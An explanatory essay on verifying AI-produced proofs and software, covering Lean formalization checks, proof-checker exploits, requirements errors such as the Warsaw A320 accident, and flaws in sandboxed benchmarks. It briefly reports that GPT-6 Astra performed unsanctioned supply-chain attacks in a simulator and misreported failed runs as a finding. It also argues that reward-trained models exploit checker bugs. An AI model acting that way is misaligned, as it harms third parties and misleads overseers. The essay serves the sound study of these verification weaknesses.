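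Another option is to have Lean try to prove the candidate equivalent to a reference formalization. Han and colleagues tested BEq+, an automatic version of this, and its verdicts agreed with the experts' on 80.6 percent of outputs. It tends to reject correct statements that are phrased differently from the reference, because the automatic search can't find a proof of equivalence.

Han and colleagues' own method breaks the reference into smaller theorems, which they call shadows. Take the theorem T that a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded and attains its maximum. One shadow, S₁, states that such a function is bounded, and another, S₂, that it attains its maximum. Lean first confirms that T implies each shadow and that the shadows together imply T. A candidate F then has to pass these checks:

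- F ⇒ S₁ and F ⇒ S₂. A candidate that mentions only boundedness fails the second. A candidate that adds an assumption, say that the function is differentiable, fails both, because it no longer covers all continuous functions.
- (S₁ and S₂) ⇒ F. A candidate that also claims that the function takes every value in between fails here, since the theorem in question doesn't include that.

Most of the checks are one-step proofs prepared in advance, which leaves little room to prove a missing conclusion from scratch. The verdicts agreed with the experts' 98.8 percent of the time. Preparing a problem takes about ten minutes once it has a reference. Han and colleagues keep the shadows hidden so that nobody can tune a system to them. But the shadows come from the reference, so any mistakes in it carry over to them. The researchers withdrew one topology problem because its reference statement was wrong.

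Judge models need no reference, which makes them attractive for new mathematics, but their accuracy depends heavily on the material. CriticLean 32B, which was trained for this job, gave the right verdict on 82.6 and 86.4 percent of two easier test sets, but on 75 percent of theorem statements from Patel and colleagues' textbooks. Feng and colleagues set a more demanding task, in which a model had to match each phrase of the English with its counterpart in Lean and mark every mismatch. The test had 460 items, each with the surrounding definitions. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8 percent on a measure that combines how many defects it found with how many of its reports were right. It found every defect in 34.3 percent of the faulty items, and in 4.5 percent of the items with two or more defects.

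Astra can miss errors and still give the right verdict, since a judge can correctly reject a translation after noticing only one of its three errors. The missed errors matter more to someone who wants to repair the translation. Feng and colleagues also gave models 146 items without the surrounding text. For 85 of these, the right answer was that faithfulness was undecidable, because the English had several reasonable readings. Astra recognized 28.2 percent of the 85, and models often gave a definite verdict instead.

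Researchers still judge all other methods against expert reading. Expert reading is slow, because four specialists spent about eight person-months on Feng and colleagues' phrase-by-phrase annotations, or nearly three hours per item. Experts also make mistakes, as the ProofNet reference and Tao's review show.

### Reading 68 conjectures

The research group Epoch AI relies on expert reading to check formal statements in its test of open problems that interested the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how they prepared 68 conjectures in Lean for AI systems to prove or disprove. Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. An autoformalization pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, checked each of them against the original.

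A program called Comparator then accepts a submission only if the theorem statement and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the trusted copy. This stops a system from proving a similar but different statement, or from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, counting solutions from inside and outside Epoch.

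Some of Erdős's problems have more than one possible meaning. Problem 741, from an earlier collection that another group's AI agent attempted, asks about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians define density in several ways because this share may never settle on one value. The agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. When a problem on Epoch's list was ambiguous, Bloom chose the question that seemed to best capture its spirit, usually the hardest one. Bloom did this knowingly and wrote down the policy, whereas the author of an airline test may settle an unclear goal by accident.

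### Seventeen million lines and one definition

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It consists of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep.

The statement is much shorter. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In ordinary notation, it reads:

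*For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is about all its other zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which the faulty version of Fermat's theorem did not account for. This statement uses n + 1, which starts at 1, so the first excluded number is −2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the condition keeps that arbitrary choice out of the hypothesis.

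A reader who accepts all this still has to trust that Mathlib's "riemannZeta" is the zeta function. Besides expert reading, the evidence for this includes theorems proved in Lean about the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* lists several, including ζ(2) = π²/6, the functional equation that relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s), and Euler's formula for ζ as a product over the primes. These theorems test the definition, and Euler's formula is an especially strong test. It determines the function wherever the real part of s is above 1, and there is only one differentiable extension from that region to the rest of the plane apart from 1. So any function that satisfies the formula and is differentiable away from 1 must equal the zeta function there. A reader still has to understand what Lean means by a product or a derivative, but those are simpler notions that thousands of other theorems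 use.

Alpöge used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted, according to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The remaining task was to check that the 17 million lines proved that statement and not another one with the same name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have a formal proof, describes how easily a proof can turn out to be of the wrong statement. Anyone can write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine basic operations on numbers so that a famous theorem looks the same on the screen but means something different.

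Volunteers closed this gap in a day. They wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, with none of Alpöge's code. Two independently written programs, one of them Comparator, then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches the one in this file. Sutherland also verified that the Mathlib files in use matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a doctored definition. Sutherland's version of the separate file covers five theorems, including a generalization of the hypothesis, and rests on 51,692 Lean declarations (definitions and proved facts), compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof.

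Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check, published the five theorems exactly as they appear in Lean, and explained why they mean what mathematicians intend. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long, less than a hundredth of the original length. Its statements were identical to the original's, so nobody had to audit their meaning again.

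### When the statement itself is long

The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case because its definitions were already in a library that people had read and used. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks concepts that the conjecture uses. People would have to read those lines to know whether a proof of the formal statement proves the conjecture itself.

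Sometimes the formal statement isn't the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code states the main result in these cases, but a reader who sees a paper with Lean code could easily assume it does.

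The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The list includes 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

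This is reasonable evidence against some errors. If a definition had left out or garbled one of the sporadic groups, the list would be incomplete, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But if the theorem states only that every finite simple group appears on the list, a definition that accidentally let in an extra group would make the theorem slightly weaker and still provable. Someone would have to read the definitions to catch that mistake.

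## Errors that remain after verification

A program can still fail its users even if a verifier has proved that it meets its formal specification and readers understand that specification correctly. The specification describes what the program does, but users want something to happen in the world, such as a plane stopping before the end of the runway.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

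In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a scheme for this gap. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes the *machine*, meaning the computer system that someone is building, from its *environment*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as the part of the real world that matters to the project. The scheme has three parts:

- The *requirement* R is a condition on the environment. It is the goal, once somebody has written it down as a statement about the world.
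- The specification S states what the machine must do, in enough detail that programmers can build it without knowing anything more about the environment.
- The *domain assumptions* D are statements about how the environment behaves, whatever the machine does.

The design is sound if the domain assumptions D and the specification S together entail the requirements R, written D, S ⊢ R. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

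Ruth Adler's requirement, R, is that she gets to Denver in time for dinner. The specification, S, is that the booking database shows the 3:10 flight. The domain assumptions, D, include that the airline honours its bookings and that the flight is on time. If a snowstorm closes Denver airport, the database is still correct, but Ruth misses dinner.

A proof about the program establishes only S. R may be the wrong requirement, or D may be false. A separate argument must also show that D and S entail R. Finally, the proof of S may rest on something faulty in its *trusted base*, which is everything the proof depends on but does not cover, such as the verifier, the compiler and the hardware.

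### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw with 70 people on board. One pilot and one passenger died.

An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Reverse thrust in mid-air could be disastrous, so the aircraft's automatic systems block it until the plane is on the ground. They have no direct way of knowing this and use sensors in the landing gear instead. For reverse thrust, the design comes down to these three statements, which apply once the pilots have selected it:

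- R: The engines reverse if and only if the plane is on the runway.
- S: The engines reverse if and only if both main shock absorbers have compressed.
- D: Both main shock absorbers have compressed if and only if the plane is on the runway.

D allows a reader to swap the condition in S for the one in R, so D and S entail R.

A storm front was crossing the airport that day. The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and came in about 20 knots faster than normal, leaning to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. In between, the pilots selected full reverse thrust and tried the brakes, but neither worked. The spoilers could also deploy if the wheels on both sides spun faster than 72 knots, but the runway was flooded. According to an account from the University of Bielefeld,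 the extra speed left so little weight on the wheels that they slid over the water without spinning fast enough. When the left shock absorber compressed, the spoilers and reversers came on within a few seconds, but only 1,275 of the runway's 2,800 metres remained. The plane left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

The software did what S required throughout, but R still failed. Since D and S entail R, D must have been false. For several seconds the plane rolled along the runway on its right wheels and nose wheel while the left shock absorber remained uncompressed. A correct proof that the software met S would not have prevented the failure.

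People can reasonably disagree about what to blame. The official investigation named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking system as a contributing factor. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the operating limit of 10, so a defender of the design could restrict D to landings within the limits. That might make D true, but the argument would then give no assurance about a landing like the one in Warsaw.

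Another option is to change S so that one compressed shock absorber is enough. That would probably have released the reversers several seconds earlier, but it would also make them easier to deploy on a plane that has bounced or is touching the runway with one wheel. The sensor condition is a checker for "the plane is on the ground", and loosening it reduces false rejects but increases false accepts. A proof can't determine how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

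### Requirements errors in spacecraft

Warsaw is one accident and may not be typical. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, covers 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed to function, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Few were coding mistakes inside a single module.

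Testers found these errors while putting the whole system together. Programmers had presumably removed many ordinary coding mistakes by then, so the study shows which errors remained but can't show that such mistakes are rare. A proof that each module met its documented requirements would have missed errors in the requirements themselves, which made up a large share of the dangerous errors.

### Bugs around a verified compiler

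The spacecraft software had no proofs. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, does. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code does. (The proof covers only programs that avoid operations to which C gives no defined meaning.)

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

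They found bugs in CompCert too. One concerned the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should give 1, but CompCert's code gave 0. This bug and five like it were in the compiler's front end, which nobody had verified. Two others came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. A certain number in a PowerPC instruction has to fit into 16 bits, so it can't be below −32,768. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. This was a false D, but it was harmless because the next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

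After the developers fixed these problems and extended the proof to more of the front end, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code bugs, even after about six years of processor time. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, which optimise the code, but Csmith found none in CompCert's.

Developers leave parts out of a proof because proofs have taken so much work. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that specifications and proofs made up 87 percent of CompCert's original roughly 35,000 lines, and that the first correctness proofs for an operating system kernel took around 20 person-years.

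### Bugs around verified servers

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers. It is hard to keep the servers in agreement when machines crash and messages go missing, and each prototype had a proof that it did this correctly. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols.

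Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk, or in the libraries and runtime beneath it. One server was written as if a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of one arrived. Another system's algorithm was proved correct for a reliable network, but the code sent its updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

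One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet, a system from Microsoft Research. Its code stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of consistency didn't include the property. They added a comment to the code saying so. The omission might matter to anyone using the system to count things or transfer money, because verification doesn't rule out carrying out a request twice.

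The remaining three were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's messages to check whether a proof had succeeded, but it stopped reading too early. If the solver behind the verifier crashed, the tool reported success, even for a program that asserted "false". The solver did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of known bugs in the protocols to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. This protection is weaker when the two mistakes are not independent, as when a language model writes the specification while looking at the faulty program. The "misled" specifications that Wang and colleagues counted arose this way.

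The researchers also looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, since those systems are much larger and have many more users.

### A published list of assumptions

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a small operating system core that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers publish a list of what their proofs take for granted, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven items:

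- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The code that manages processor caches and address translation is correct.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a good initial state.
- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe. The proof checker can't confirm that they have.
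- No device writes to memory behind the processor's back. A faulty disk driver, for example, could cause a device to overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which they could.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. Someone can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the model doesn't include timing. The proof therefore shows only that nothing leaks through the channels in the model.

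seL4's users used to have to trust the compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now proves that the compiler's output matches the kernel's source code. The proof also assumes that its underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked it correctly. seL4's developers consider both assumptions very likely to be true and advise anyone who is worried to worry first about the seven assumptions already listed.

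### A compression library under attack

In one 2026 case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the common compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data. A library that copied every file without shrinking it would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover the compression method itself.

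*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how its author had an AI agent attack the library. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated, often malformed inputs. Sixteen fuzzers made about 106 million runs in 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

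They found two flaws elsewhere. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes of data, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The round-trip theorem doesn't rule out this crash because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file made another way.

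The other flaw was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. It computed this sum in 64 bits, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then read data of almost any length into a space of 23 bytes and overwrote whatever came next in memory. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that time.

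The count of zero is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the theorems than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors even in ordinary code that nobody has proved anything about, and the agent credited Lean's type system. The agent's tools mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed wrong output that caused neither.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's *kernel* is the small program that checks every finished proof. Bugs in Lean's proof-writing tools matter much less than kernel bugs, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof those tools produce.

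The kernels that check proofs have bugs too. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) repeats an estimate that Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé don't think this threatens CompCert, because its developers would have to run into such a bug by accident, in a way that looks innocent to readers and produces errors too rare for testing to catch. This is a good argument if the developers are honest, but it doesn't apply to someone who is looking for such a bug.

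In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of a rival proof checker that is itself verified, presented a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Kumar hadn't solved it. Lean's kernel skipped some checks on one complicated kind of definition, and Kumar used this to make it accept a proof of "false", from which anything follows.

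According to the July 28 release notes for the repaired version (Lean, 2026), the exploit worked even with Comparator, the program that checks whether a submitted theorem matches a trusted statement. Comparator couldn't have caught the exploit because the statement matched and the proof was invalid.

The usual defence is to run several independently written checkers. If an accidental error has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping past each of two checkers, and their bugs are unrelated, the chance of its slipping past both is one in a trillion. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Extra checkers protect less against a deliberate attacker, who only has to find one more bug for each additional checker. Lean's developers now advise people who may receive malicious proofs to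 update nanoda as well, and they plan to support more independent checkers.

A second false proof followed in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Together, these results "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used a Lean shortcut that accepts the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The shortcut appears in Lean's list of the axioms the theorem uses, so this trick is much easier to detect than Kumar's.

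People who examined the Collatz "disproof" could find the cheat, but the same cheat inside millions of lines written by an AI system would be much harder to spot. If a developer rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, training will reinforce the use of any bug in the checker that the model happens to find.

### Whether only specification errors remain

People often say that once code is formally verified, only specification errors remain. The table groups the bugs found in the three searches above by location. It omits a few CompCert crashes because Yang and colleagues don't say where they occurred.

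| Location of the bug | CompCert | Distributed systems | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unverified code around it | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Verification tools or language runtime | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Formal description of the processor | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The summary assumes that verified code meets its specification. The evidence for this is strong, since three teams searched hard for exceptions, using different methods, and found none. However, experts chose what to verify in the first two cases, and the third search lasted less than a day.

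It also assumes that all the code that runs is verified, which was false in every case. Unverified code had 18 of the 26 bugs. This assumption is the easiest to fix. CompCert's developer extended the proof to more of the front end, and AI agents can now write proofs cheaply, so cost is becoming a weaker reason to leave a parser unverified. Some code at the boundary with the hardware, such as seL4's assembly, will still be unverified.

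Verification also assumes that the trusted base works. Among honest users it nearly always does, and when it fails, it more often crashes than accepts a false theorem. People and AI tools found the failures of July and September 2026 by looking for them, so how safe the assumption is depends on who writes the proofs.

Finally, the processor, the network and the landing gear have to behave as the designers assumed. Whether a mistake here counts as a specification error depends on how broadly the term is defined. If it covers everything that people wrote down wrongly or left out, the PowerPC description, the UDP packets and the unverified parser all qualify, and the summary is almost true because it excludes very little. If it means only that S is wrong, it covers 2 of the 26 bugs.

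The small number of specification errors is misleading, because a fuzzer can find a crash or a disagreement between compilers but not a requirement that nobody thought of. Fonseca and colleagues found the IronFleet omission by reading. In Lutz's study, testers compared the software with what a spacecraft needed, and requirements were a main source of trouble. Verification removes one kind of error very thoroughly, but the available counts don't show how the other kinds compare in the systems people use.

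### Proofs about AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for extending proofs to what an AI system does in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is D and the safety specification is R. The proof would therefore cover the requirement, whereas ordinary program proofs cover only S, but somebody first has to write D in a formal language.

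Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification can't work for the dangers people care about most. Proofs are about symbols, and a proof can't establish how well those symbols match the physical world. The most serious threats involve systems too complicated to model, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a world model that includes a good deal of human biology.

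The point about symbols is correct, but it applies equally to seL4, which is still useful. The proposal makes its guarantees relative to a world model for this reason. The objection about complexity is harder to answer. One reply is that D has to be true but not precise, and a cautious D can expose some errors as failed proofs before they cause accidents. Suppose the A320's designers had assumed only that the second shock absorber compresses at some point within ten seconds of touchdown. This was true in Warsaw. But R does not follow from this D and the same S, so the proof would have failed before any plane landed.

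However, the model may be so conservative that nothing useful can be proved. If we know for certain only that a molecule might interact with any protein in the body, we cannot prove it safe, and a system that acts only on proofs will do nothing. The approach therefore suits tasks where people can write down a D that is both true and informative, such as controlling a valve or dividing memory between programs. It is much less promising for an adviser or research assistant, because there R is as difficult to write as D.

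Another option is to monitor D while the system runs and switch to a safe fallback if D turns out to be false. This works for a factory robot that can stop, but a plane cannot safely pause in the middle of a landing, and the crew in Warsaw could not override the lock on the reversers.

Writing proofs was a major bottleneck in 2024, but AI progress has removed it, at least for short programs. World models haven't become easier to validate to the same degree, because that takes measurements. Errors in the model also matter more when the system is more capable. A system that searches many plans for one that is provably safe and scores well will tend to favour plans that exploit errors in D, as Kumar did with the kernel. Simulated worlds have the same weakness. The A320's assumptions had to account only for bad weather and tired crews, neither of which was searching for flaws.

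## Sandboxes with automatic outcome checks

Developers can often avoid needing a formal world model by letting an AI system act inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which a program records and checks the effects of its actions. *Instrumentation* means setting up the environment to record what the checker needs, such as a changed file or a new row in a database. Each check covers only one attempt from one starting point, but developers don't have to translate the task into logic.

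### The parts of an instrumented task

Suppose Ruth Adler's airline finds out why nobody met her with a wheelchair in Denver: its booking program deletes special requests whenever a passenger changes flights. The airline asks an AI agent to fix the program. To check the fix automatically, someone has to prepare four things:

- The *starting state* is everything in the sandbox before the agent begins. Here it is a copy of the faulty program and a test database with one invented passenger, who has a Friday flight and a wheelchair request. Every attempt gets a fresh copy, so that one attempt can't affect the next.
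- The *permitted actions* are what the agent can do. It can read and edit files and run commands, but it can't reach the internet or the live booking system.
- The *log* records every command, its output and every changed file.
- The *end-state test* is a program that runs when the agent has finished. It moves the test passenger to a Thursday flight and looks for the wheelchair request in the new booking. It also runs the program's older tests, in case the fix broke something else.

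The agent passes if the requested change is present and the older tests succeed. The end-state test doesn't use the log of the agent's actions, so two attempts that finish with the same files get the same score.

Benchmark designers often build tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that SWE-Bench Pro, for example, takes past feature changes from code repositories. The model has to add the feature so that the new tests pass and the existing functions still work. These tasks take little work to make because programmers had already written the tests.

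### Real software and imitations

A sandbox runs real software, while a simulator imitates something. When the agent in the airline example enters a command, a computer executes it, and an error in the agent's code causes a real crash. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, instead tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, in which language models simulated the agent's whole environment. Nothing the agent did could affect anyone, but the results of its commands were only a model's guesses at what was plausible.

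Many environments combine real software with simulated parts. The airline tests described earlier use a real database and a simulated customer. Tests on real software can also give misleading results when the data are unrealistic. A fix that takes a second on a test database with one passenger might take hours on the airline's own database.

### What the end state leaves out

Suppose the agent fixes the program by cancelling the old booking and creating a new one with the same requests. In the live system, every cancellation sends the passenger an email. The sandbox has no mail server, and nobody set it up to record emails, so the fix passes. After the airline installs it, passengers who change their flights get emails saying their trips are cancelled.

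The test can also reject a good solution. The agent might store special requests with the passenger instead of the flight, so that they survive any change. This is arguably a better design, but it fails because the test checks for the request in the old place.

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro for such faults and estimates that about 30 percent are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

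Some false rejects occur because tests require details that the task description never mentions, and others because the description points the model towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI explains that programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, not to recognise every correct way of making it. Other tests are too thin, so an incomplete solution passes. In the airline example, a fix that preserves wheelchair requests but still deletes requests for vegetarian meals would pass. The engineers named thin tests as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the whole benchmark, and the agents' review did so in 4.1 percent.

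The best models' score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3 percent must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Models might pass these because the tests check too little, because they guess an unstated detail, or because their training data included the original change. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

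### 296 patches and four maintainers

Better tests would fix many of these faults, but tests can't detect some qualities. A *patch* (a proposed change to a program) can pass every test and still be so convoluted that the next programmer struggles to work with it. The *maintainers* of an open-source project read each patch and decide whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with the results of an automatic test.

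METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 software issues that works much like SWE-Bench Pro. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. METR didn't tell them who had written which patch, though it admits they might have guessed.

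Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent became a score of 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the automatic test on about 58 percent of the issues, while the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

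The reasons for rejection included:

- Code quality: the patch was verbose, for example, or didn't follow the project's standards.
- Damage elsewhere: the patch broke other code in the project.
- Core functionality: the patch had bugs or didn't resolve the issue.

METR's automatic test was not designed to catch poor code quality. The other two kinds of failure are ordinary false accepts, which more thorough tests might have prevented. The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 mostly replaced patches that failed the tests with patches whose only fault was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

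The automatic tests seem to have rarely rejected valid patches. The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. METR's sample was small and not random, but people had also screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68 percent comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would make the gap about 16 to 30 points. METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty. The gap also differed by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but that evidence mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when released.

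METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompting might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without the automatic checks they normally see, and the study covered one benchmark and one agent setup. However, METR asked the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked its own tests, which favoured the models.

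The study's biggest limitation today is its age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and current models are far better programmers, so 24 points is not an estimate of the present gap. The study does show that a patch can pass the tests without meeting the needs of the people who have to work with it, and that this happened about half the time for 2025 models.

### Hand-graded work in late 2026

Epoch AI has newer evidence on the wider question of how well scores on checkable tasks predict useful work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye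 (2026) count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An end-state test that checked for completed runs and a written report could easily have passed this work.

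Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. But on Epoch's own work, Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65, a difference the index doesn't show.

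Epoch's comparison is weaker evidence about end-state tests than METR's study. METR had two kinds of grader score the same patches, whereas Epoch compared different tasks, and many of the benchmarks in its index are not sandboxes. The sample is also small, with about a dozen tasks from one employer. The averages don't fully reflect progress either, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

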